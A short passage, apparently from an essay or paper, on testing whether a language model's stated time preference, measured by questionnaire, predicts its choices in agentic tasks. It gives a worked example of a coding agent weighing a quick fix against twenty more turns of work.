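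Imitation also does not rule out an effective time preference. If a model copied human impatience and reliably acted on it when managing a budget, its users would bear the consequences even though the impatience was copied. An experimenter can test for such a preference by checking whether the discount curve from a questionnaire predicts the model's decisions in tasks where it has to go through the delay itself. For example, a coding agent could submit a quick repair for a score of 1 or work for another 20 turns for a score of 2. If it discounts exponentially and expects to succeed, continuing implies a γ above 0.966 per turn. The questionnaire would have to describe its delays in turns as well, because a rate measured in dollars and months cannot be used to predict this choice.
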